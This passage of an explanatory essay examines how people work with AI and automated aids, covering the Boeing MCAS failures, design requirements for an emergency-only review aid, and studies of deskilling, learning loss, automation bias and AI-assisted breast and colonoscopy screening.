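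The pilots didn't know which system they were struggling against. The Phnom Penh Post reported that Indonesia's investigators found no mention of MCAS in the flight manual or crew training. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing had rejected an indicator light for it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing had followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, but the Lion Air crew took longer. Three seconds is close to the average takeover time in the driving studies, but those drivers received a clear request to take over. The Lion Air pilots had several alarms and no message that named the fault.

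The aircraft had behaved the same way on its previous flight, and that crew, who hadn't heard of MCAS either, landed safely. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2019), a third pilot happened to be riding in the cockpit, and after the three had discussed the problem, the captain cut the electrical power to the tail. The failure was therefore survivable, but the outcome seems to have depended on the third pilot being there.

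Informing the pilots was not enough. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for an unwanted movement of the stabiliser, but the Ethiopian crash happened four months later. The FAA concluded that safe flight must not depend on how quickly a crew carries out such a procedure, and it required changes to the system as well as new training.

| | Original MCAS | After the redesign |
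|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, which the software compares |
| Repeated action | Could act again five seconds after the pilot released the switch | Acts once, and not again until the angle has returned to a low value |
| Limit on its effect | Fixed movement each time, whatever the stabiliser's position | Stops while the pilot can still control the nose with the column |
| Alert that the sensors disagree | Worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display | Works on every aircraft |

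### Requirements for an emergency-only aid

Suppose the company gives its reviewer an aid that does nothing until she approves an answer that recommends a dangerously high dose of medicine. The aid then holds the answer back from the customer.

The aid needs a trigger that one bad input can't set off. If it compares doses with a single reference list and someone corrupts the list, it will keep holding correct answers and may let dangerous ones through. With two independent lists, it can detect a disagreement but can't tell which list is right. The redesigned MCAS can stay inactive when its sensors disagree, because the aircraft normally flies safely without it. When the dose lists disagree, the aid should instead show both figures to the reviewer.

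If the trigger stays silent for a long time, the company still won't know whether it works. The F-16's engineers staged more than a thousand emergencies before the system entered service, and the company can test its trigger the same way by planting faulty answers. It should also test thousands of sound answers, since false alarms matter most when real emergencies are rare. Even a well-tested trigger will miss mistakes that nobody thought to define, such as an answer that misstates the refund policy in confident, ordinary language, so the reviewer still has to read the answers.

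The aid also needs an action that is safe whenever it might act, even by mistake. A climb with the wings level is usually safe for an F-16, and its effect lasts only seconds. Holding an answer is usually safe too. But if a customer writes that a child has just swallowed too many tablets, a delay could be deadly, so the aid should send the emergency number at once while the reviewer checks the rest. Where no single action is safe, the aid should only warn the reviewer.

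Finally, the reviewer has to know that the aid exists, see when it has acted, and be able to release an answer that it has wrongly held. Once she has released an answer and given a reason, the aid shouldn't hold it again on the same evidence. She should practise this in training, because in ordinary work she may go months without seeing the aid act.

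## Doctors, programmers and students after the AI is taken away

The F-16's recovery system leaves the flying to the pilot until seconds before a crash. Many AI aids instead help with every case, routine or difficult, so their users get little practice working alone, like long-haul pilots with an autopilot. The company's reviewer might use an aid for a year and then have to work without it when the supplier's servers go down.

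If she does badly that day, she may have lost a skill she once had. She may have joined the company after the aid arrived and never learned to check answers without it. Or she may still have the skill but give up on hard questions sooner than she used to. These problems need different remedies, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. An AI aid can analyse the camera's video and mark possible growths on the screen.

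Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such an aid at the end of 2021. From then on, the aid was on or off depending on the date of the examination. They compared unaided examinations from about three months before the aid arrived with those from the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

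The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before they had the AI aid and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the researchers estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma had fallen by 31% (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

The doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they had come to rely on the aid and became less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while an AI was helping. If that habit carried over to days without the aid, the doctors would have missed growths they could still recognise, which is closer to a lapse of attention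 than to deskilling.

But the aid may not have caused the decline. The four centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with the aid. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment did not capture. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

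The results with the aid on make this explanation more plausible. In those examinations, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% from before they had any AI. Deskilling could produce this pattern if the aid made up for only part of the loss. A change in the patients or the workload would also produce it, by lowering both rates.

The decline was also uneven. It was 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and less than four points at each of the others. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women's rate may have been unusually high in the first period, in which case it would have dropped somewhat anyway. That seems more likely than the AI affecting women so much more, which would be hard to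 explain.

The study did not include similar centres that had no AI during the same months, a comparison that would have ruled out many of these explanations. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skill this way, and listed the season, trends over time and changes in the patients as possible causes of the Polish result. The result is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it is too weak to support a claim that AI has made doctors worse.

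### Norwegian doctors before, during and after

A later trial tested for the same decline and didn't find it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without an AI aid, then with one, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

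| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group did significantly better or worse after losing the aid than before using it.

This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the aid, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, they had little reason to get worse without it. The less experienced doctors had 17 more months of practice by the last phase than in the first, which should have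 improved their performance and could have hidden some harm from the aid.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the aid when the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any harm may therefore fade once people get used to working alone again, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost skill.

If so, alternating between days with and without the aid may not be enough to maintain people's skills. In the flight simulations, ten minutes of manual work made people better at noticing failures. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations in the second period without the aid, yet found fewer adenomas in those examinations than before.

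Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after doctors began using AI, and the doctors who were best at finding adenomas kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result reassuring. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, so the study can't show whether they would have improved more without the AI.

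### Students who never learn the method

Randomised experiments provide much firmer evidence on learning. Bastani and colleagues' *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) describes a trial with high school mathematics students in Turkey. In each session, the students practised problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any help. During practice, one group also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4, a second had a version designed with teachers' input to give hints instead of answers, and a third had no AI. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023.

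Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* gives the results relative to the students without AI:

| | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided assistant | 127% higher | About the same |

If the students without AI had averaged 60 marks on the exam, those who had used the ordinary assistant would have averaged about 50. They had used it to get through the practice problems and learned less of the method. This differs from deskilling because the students hadn't yet learned the method, which the sessions were meant to teach them.

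The guided assistant prevented the harm. Its users did more than twice as well during practice as students with a textbook and notes, but no better on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both assistants worked. The company would make the same mistake if it judged a new reviewer's progress by how many errors she catches with the aid on.

### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

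Working programmers have the same problem when they learn something new on the job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who regularly used Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

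The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on average, or 0.74 standard deviations. They finished about two minutes faster, but this difference could easily have been chance. Anthropic, the AI company where the research took place, says in its summary that participants knew in advance about the quiz. This gave them a reason to learn, although the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

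The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining faults in code. Shen and Tamkin suggest this was because the programmers with AI had met fewer errors of their own, typically one compared with three for those without it. Checking an AI's code takes the same skill, so an assistant that prevents errors while people are learning may leave them less able to catch its errors later.

Their quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how they used the assistant. The groups that had the AI write most of the code or repeatedly asked it to fix and check their work, twelve people in all, averaged between 24% and 39%. The groups that asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, also twelve people, averaged between 65% and 86%. Seven of these twelve asked only conceptual questions and averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI. They were also faster than everyone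 except those who had the AI do all the work.

Participants chose their own approaches, so the more able or curious ones may simply have asked better questions. Each group also had only two to seven people. But people who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it, which suggests that the thinking made the difference. Requiring a reviewer to retype the aid's verdict would probably help her just as little.

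Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant and expected more harm from agents, which edit the code themselves. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of help by asking 54 computer science students to build a small web game. Some had an agent that edited their files, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples they had to adapt. The students with the agent finished the game more quickly and accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code.

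The students then had to add features to the game without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started from a more complete game. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the advantage reversed. The adjustment is not entirely fair, since a chatbot user whose game was as good as an agent user's was probably already a stronger programmer, so the questions about the code are better evidence of harm.

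They measured understanding of a particular program, though, which is narrower than skill. A good programmer may not understand a program she didn't write, just as a good operator can lose track of the state of a plant. She could recover by reading the code, which someone who never learned to program could not do. Among the students with the agent, those who knew less about web programming produced games as accurate as those of the more knowledgeable students, but understood them less well.

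### Giving up after ten minutes of help

People can also do worse at something they already know. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Two used fraction problems and one used reading questions. In each, some participants had an AI assistant for the first part of the session, which lasted roughly ten minutes. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone answered three more questions alone. They could skip any question, and they lost no money for skipping or answering wrongly.

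| Final three questions | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, without ever using AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, without ever using AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

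The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass that test without knowing fractions. In the second experiment, everyone had to solve at least one easy problem before the AI appeared. The comparison group also had a sidebar that vanished before the final questions, so both groups were interrupted in a similar way. The difference in problems solved shrank by more than half but remained significant, while the difference in problems skipped was no longer significant.

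Giving up explains only part of the result. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, and the others solved about 83%. The others had just worked through 11 problems by themselves, and ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions, so some of the gap may come from their practice rather than from anything the AI users lost.

As with the programmers, the people who asked the AI for answers did worst. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group did this, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the people who had no AI. Both kinds of AI user had done about equally well at the start, so it is less likely that those who asked for answers were weaker at fractions. They may still have been less interested in the task.

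Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers from AI change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. This is plausible, but they tested people immediately after removing the AI, and the effect might have gone by the next morning. Participants also had much less reason to persist than a doctor with a patient in front of her or a reviewer whose manager will see her mistakes.

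Liu and colleagues asked participants not to use other AI tools but relied largely on their honesty. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials on another recruitment site, between a quarter and a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If participants in Liu and colleagues' experiments did the same, the effect could have looked larger or smaller than it was, depending on which group cheated more.

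### Customer-service workers who keep the gains

Some workers do better after losing an AI than they did before they had it. *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes customer-service workers who used an AI that suggested replies. The AI had learned from successful conversations, so its suggestions passed the most skilled workers' habits on to the others. When it went down unexpectedly, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who had never used it.

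Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the research, reports that these workers also did better during outages than they had before the AI arrived. This mostly answers the objection that they might have been better workers to begin with, though part of the improvement could still have come from more months in the job. The lasting gains were largest among workers who had used the AI more and followed its suggestions more closely.

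That last result seems to contradict the experiments, in which the people who relied most on the AI learned least. The results probably differ because people had to learn different things. A customer-service worker who reads a good reply, sends it and sees that it solves the problem has learned a reply she can use when another customer has the same problem. But a student who copies the answer to one equation hasn't learned the method she needs to solve a different one in the exam.

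An AI that marks growths on a screen might teach trainee doctors in a similar way, by showing them what they would have missed. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies. But they studied only six doctors, using existing records. In the larger Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors did not clearly keep their gains.

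What the reviewer learns would depend largely on what the aid displays. She will soon know the refund period if the aid shows that an answer is wrong because the period is 30 days, not 60, but she will learn nothing about refunds, however long she uses it, if it shows only a 98% chance that the answer is correct.

### Lost skill, missing skill or lost patience

A company can tell these three problems apart by giving its reviewers an unhurried test without the aid, provided it has a record of how well they did before they had the aid. The same test separates a lost skill from a lapse of attention.

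| | Lost the skill | Never learned it | Gives up sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result before the aid | Good | Poor, or no record | Good |
| Result without the aid, with time and a reason to try | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Likely remedy | Regular work without the aid | Training in which the aid gives hints or explanations instead of answers | An attempt of her own before the aid's answer appears |

The record of reviewers' skill before the aid is the part companies are most likely to lack. Without it, they can't tell a reviewer who has lost the skill from one who never had it. New reviewers should therefore take the test before they first use the aid, and again every few months.

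Researchers have the same problem on a larger scale. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' usage data shows which tasks people do with AI but not whether they could do them alone. Controlled experiments measure that ability better, but only for small groups over short periods. Fan proposes linking the usage records of people who agree to it with independent tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work. Until someone does this, nobody can say whether AI is eroding skills across a whole profession.

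### When the loss cancels the gain

Even if an aid does erode skill, it may be worth having. Let *g* be the improvement over a person's original performance when the aid is on, *l* the loss when it is off, and *u* the share of cases she handles without it. On average, her performance changes by:

(1 − *u*) × *g* − *u* × *l*

The gain and the loss cancel out when:

*u* = *g* / (*g* + *l*)

Colonoscopy provides real numbers for this, although they come from different studies. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the AI caused the whole 6.0-point decline in Poland, the break-even share of examinations done without the aid is 8.1 / (8.1 + 6.0), or 57%. A doctor who worked without the aid more often than that would find adenomas in fewer patients overall than if she had never used it.

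The true figure could be much lower. Budzyń and colleagues note that the doctors in such trials may have used AI regularly, so their unaided performance may already have dropped. If it had dropped by 6.0 points, 6.0 points of the 8.1-point gain would only have restored what they had lost. The real gain would be 2.1 points, and the break-even share would be 26%.

The gain also varies between trials. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it, a difference of 12.5 points. The table gives the break-even share for both estimates of the gain, assuming a loss of 6.0 points in each case.

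| Measured gain | Had unaided performance already dropped? | Gain over original performance | Break-even share of unaided cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.1 points (20 trials) | No | 8.1 points | 57% |
| 8.1 points (20 trials) | Yes, by 6.0 points | 2.1 points | 26% |
| 12.5 points (Danish trial) | No | 12.5 points | 68% |
| 12.5 points (Danish trial) | Yes, by 6.0 points | 6.5 points | 52% |

In the Polish centres, the doctors found fewer adenomas even with the aid than they had before it arrived, so there was no gain to offset the loss. If the patients and the workload had stayed the same, this would mean that the aid did harm however often the doctors used it, but they probably had not stayed the same. In Norway, the less experienced doctors gained 7.6 points with the aid and had no measurable loss afterwards, so for them the aid would be worth using for any share of their colonoscopies.

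An aid that is off only during rare outages will nearly always do more good than harm. If a doctor gains 8.1 points with the aid, loses 6.0 without it and works unaided in 1% of examinations, the average gain is almost eight points. Outages are a stronger argument against an aid when the unaided cases are much more dangerous than the rest. A pilot, for example, may have to fly by hand unexpectedly only once in years, but the safety of the whole aircraft can depend on it.

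The reviewer's case is less favourable. Suppose she originally catches six of the ten bad answers each day. With the aid she catches eight, because it flags six and she finds two of the four it misses. After a year, she would catch only four without it. Then *g* and *l* are both two, and the break-even share is 50%. But if her skill has faded, she will also find fewer of the errors the aid misses. If she now finds one of those four instead of two, the gain falls to one and the break-even share to 33%.

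The company also has to count the share of bad answers that the reviewer checks unaided, not just the share of all answers. Under the person-in-reserve rule, she works unaided only on the 50 answers in a thousand that the aid passes to her, or 5%, which is well below 33%. But if the aid is good at spotting doubtful answers, those 50 might include eight of the ten bad ones, and a loss of skill would affect 80% of the errors. Having more time for each answer might make up for some of the loss, but only if she still knows how to use that time.

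## Breast screening in which the AI's role depends on the scan

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer do much the same job as the company's reviewer. In Germany, they read hundreds of mammograms (breast X-rays) a week and find cancer in about six of every 1,000 women. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan, but they still miss some cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures from 2011 to 2016 showing that German screening detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers.

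Two large studies tested AIs whose role depends on how suspicious they rate the scan, unlike the colonoscopy aids, which gave the same kind of help in every case. In both studies, at least one radiologist still read every scan, so neither went as far as the person-in-reserve rule, under which the AI would clear the ordinary scans alone.

### Three paths through the German system

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 at 12 German screening sites. The AI scores each scan from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). The researchers set two cut-offs so that about 60% of scans would fall below the lower one and about 1.5% above the upper one. The AI offers an opinion only where its confidence is high, which is a form of confidence-based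 routing.

A scan that scores below the lower cut-off appears in the radiologist's worklist with a "normal" tag. The radiologist opens it, typically spends 16 seconds on it and agrees. If the second radiologist also sees nothing suspicious, the woman needs no further tests. Either radiologist can overrule the tag and send the scan to a consensus conference, where the two of them and a head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman for more tests.

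A scan between the cut-offs has no tag and never sets off an alert. The radiologist typically reads it in 30 seconds with no advice from the AI, but can tell from the missing tag that the AI did not rate the scan as clearly normal.

A scan above the upper cut-off looks the same at first. If the radiologist calls it suspicious, no alert appears and the scan goes to the conference. If the radiologist calls it normal, the "safety net" alert marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to look again. The radiologist can then change the assessment or reject the alert. Radiologists typically spent 99 seconds reading a scan on this path.

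Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI. At least one of the two radiologists reading a woman's scan used it for 260,739 women, and neither did for the other 201,079. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

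The adjustment matters because the radiologists did not choose their software at random. Some used the AI software to read the scans tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious areas. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for the AI's rating and for which radiologists had read the scan. They also tested their method on an imaginary intervention that should have had no effect, and estimated an effect of 0.8% (−9.9% to 11.6%). This is reassuring, but the interval is wide enough to allow a bias more than half the size of the reported gain.

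It is also unclear how much the extra cancers matter. The increase was one cancer per 1,000 women, of which 0.6 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never become dangerous, and treating those does harm. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000 women, but that increase may be due to chance.

### How often the alert was right

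| Stage | Scans in the AI group |
|---|---|
| The AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The woman was recalled | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists and the conference filtered out most of the false alarms, so 38% of the women they recalled after an alert had cancer, compared with about 18% of all recalled women in the AI group. The other 337 women recalled after an alert had further tests and did not have cancer.

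Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would have missed these 204 cancers without the alert. This probably overstates the alert's effect, because for more than half the women in the AI group, only one radiologist used the AI, and the other could have spotted some of these cancers independently.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were right. Most women with a rejected alert presumably had no further tests, so a missed cancer would be found only when it caused symptoms or at a later screening. Eisemann and colleagues plan to look at these cases after two to three years.

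The number of false alarms depends on the AI's cut-off for flagging scans. In a British study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI flagged 12.4% of scans for an extra check after the normal reading. Senior readers checked 1,345 flagged scans, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 flags. About 90% of the checks took no longer than an ordinary reading. In a simulation, a stricter cut-off would have produced 896 flags and still caught ten of the 11 cancers. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, tested a similar extra check in Hungary and found 0.7 to 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women.

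If the company copied the German design and its alerts were equally common and accurate, the reviewer would see about nine alerts in a day of 1,000 answers and catch slightly less than one extra bad answer. That seems worth nine interruptions. At the British rate, she would have to recheck 124 answers a day.

### One reader or two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 105,934 women were randomly assigned to screening with AI or to the usual two readers without it. In the AI group, each scan got a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

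The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the software hid these marks at first. The researchers told radiologists to turn the marks on only at the end of their own reading, and to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the combined number of screen-detected and interval cancers.

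| | With AI | Two readers, no AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Ratio 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4% to 84.2%) | 73.8% (68.9% to 78.3%) | *p* = 0.031 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | Ratio 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |

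The workload figure counts readings rather than hours, and radiologists may spend longer on a scan when they know nobody else will read it. The saving is probably still large.

The trial doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that the AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial does show that screening with AI was unlikely to result in over 20% more interval cancers, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

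The higher sensitivity may also overstate the benefit. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some may be cancers that the next screening would have caught at a later stage, and finding those early is a real benefit. Others may never have caused harm, but detecting them still raises sensitivity. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and the AI group had no more of the least aggressive in situ growths, which suggests a real benefit. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, so some overdiagnosis remains possible.

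The risk score is the AI's estimate of how likely cancer is, not of how likely the AI is to be wrong, so a cancer it fails to detect gets a low score and only one reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the AI from the Swedish trial on Norwegian scans. Only 45.0% of interval cancers had a score of 10, so more than half would have had a single reader under the Swedish rule. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5%). A second reader might not have caught the interval cancers with lower scores, however, since two Norwegian radiologists had already missed them and some were probably not yet visible.

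Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score at the start. They wanted radiologists to know that cancer was rare among the low scores, so that they would raise fewer false alarms there, and more common among the high scores, so that they would miss less. But Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, points out in an article by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more cancers when cancers are rarer. A radiologist may correctly call a low-scoring scan clear because they expected to find nothing, rather than because they examined it carefully.

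Sorting the scans also helps vigilance less than one might expect, because cancer is still rare in the scans that remain. Wolfe calculates that if 0.4% of women have cancer, removing half the scans raises the share with cancer to only 0.8%. The German AI did better, but radiologists still found cancer in only about one in 64 of the scans it didn't tag "normal". The reviewer would be much better off if her aid passed her 50 answers of which eight, or about one in six, were bad.

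### Wrong suggestions and experienced radiologists

Both systems made mistakes, but neither study was designed to measure how those mistakes affected the radiologists. Smaller experiments measured that effect by deliberately showing radiologists wrong suggestions.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

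| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of these scans wrong. The experiment doesn't show how many of these errors came from over-reliance, because nobody read the scans without a suggestion. The 12 scans may also have been harder than the others.

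*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) did make that comparison. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 scans alone and then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten of the 14 to between five and six. Eye-tracking showed that readers also fixed their gaze on points in these scans slightly less often with the AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

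Part of the decline could have occurred because readers were less inclined to recall anyone in the second round, which would make them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. They did raise fewer false alarms on healthy scans that the AI wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% of them, compared with 21% when reading alone. But a fall of 32 percentage points is large, and it fits the idea that people stop looking when the AI marks nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advised developers to prioritize reducing missed cancers, because readers can dismiss a false mark.

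Two results suggest that radiologists are fairly willing to overrule an AI that flags too many scans. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, either an AI or a person gave the first reading and a radiologist gave the second. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI rather than a person. The Swedish radiologists also recalled only 38.9% of the women in the extra-high-risk group, despite their instructions.

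### Advice that comes after the person's own judgment

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends withholding the AI's opinion until the radiologist has decided. He calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring on someone else's answer, but his own experiment gives it little support.

In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. They altered 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they abandoned a correct answer for it in 61 of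 180 (33.9%). The most experienced readers did so in 28.3% of cases. The 36.1% may also include mistakes that the radiologists would have made alone, so the benefit of showing the advice second could be even smaller than the difference between the two rates.

Adding a heat map of the areas that most influenced the AI's recommendation roughly halved both figures. But the heat maps seem to have come in the last of three rounds with the same scans, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement. The experiment also had only six readers, and its AI was wrong 30% of the time, which is much worse than one a hospital would use.

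Wrong advice can therefore still persuade people when it comes after they have made their own judgment. The German alert has a different advantage, which is that it can push a radiologist only towards suspicion. It appears only after someone has called a scan normal, so it can't lead anyone to drop a correct suspicion. When a false alert persuades a radiologist, the conference can still correct the mistake. It decided against recall in about half of the cases in which a radiologist had accepted the alert. The worst likely result of a false alert is an unnecessary recall, which is distressing but much less harmful than a missed cancer.

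The reviewer's aid could work the same way. It would alert her only after she approved an answer, and would never question a rejection. A false alert would then take a few minutes of her time.

### Cancers in scans marked normal

The German "normal" tag lacks this protection, because radiologists see it before they read the scan. It saves time only because they look more briefly at tagged scans, which might also lead them to miss a cancer.

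The PRAIM figures contain a hint of this. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans with the tag, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, they found 25 among 107,164 scans that the AI had rated normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance. It could also have arisen because radiologists who noticed something odd in a tagged scan switched to their usual software to examine it, which would have moved the cancer into the comparison group.

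Even 36 cancers would be only about 2% of the 1,679 found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the scans that the AI rated normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI (4.9% to 29.9%) and recalls 15.0% lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer scans to read. Screening would have missed 20 of the cancers found in the AI group and avoided 1,885 false alarms.

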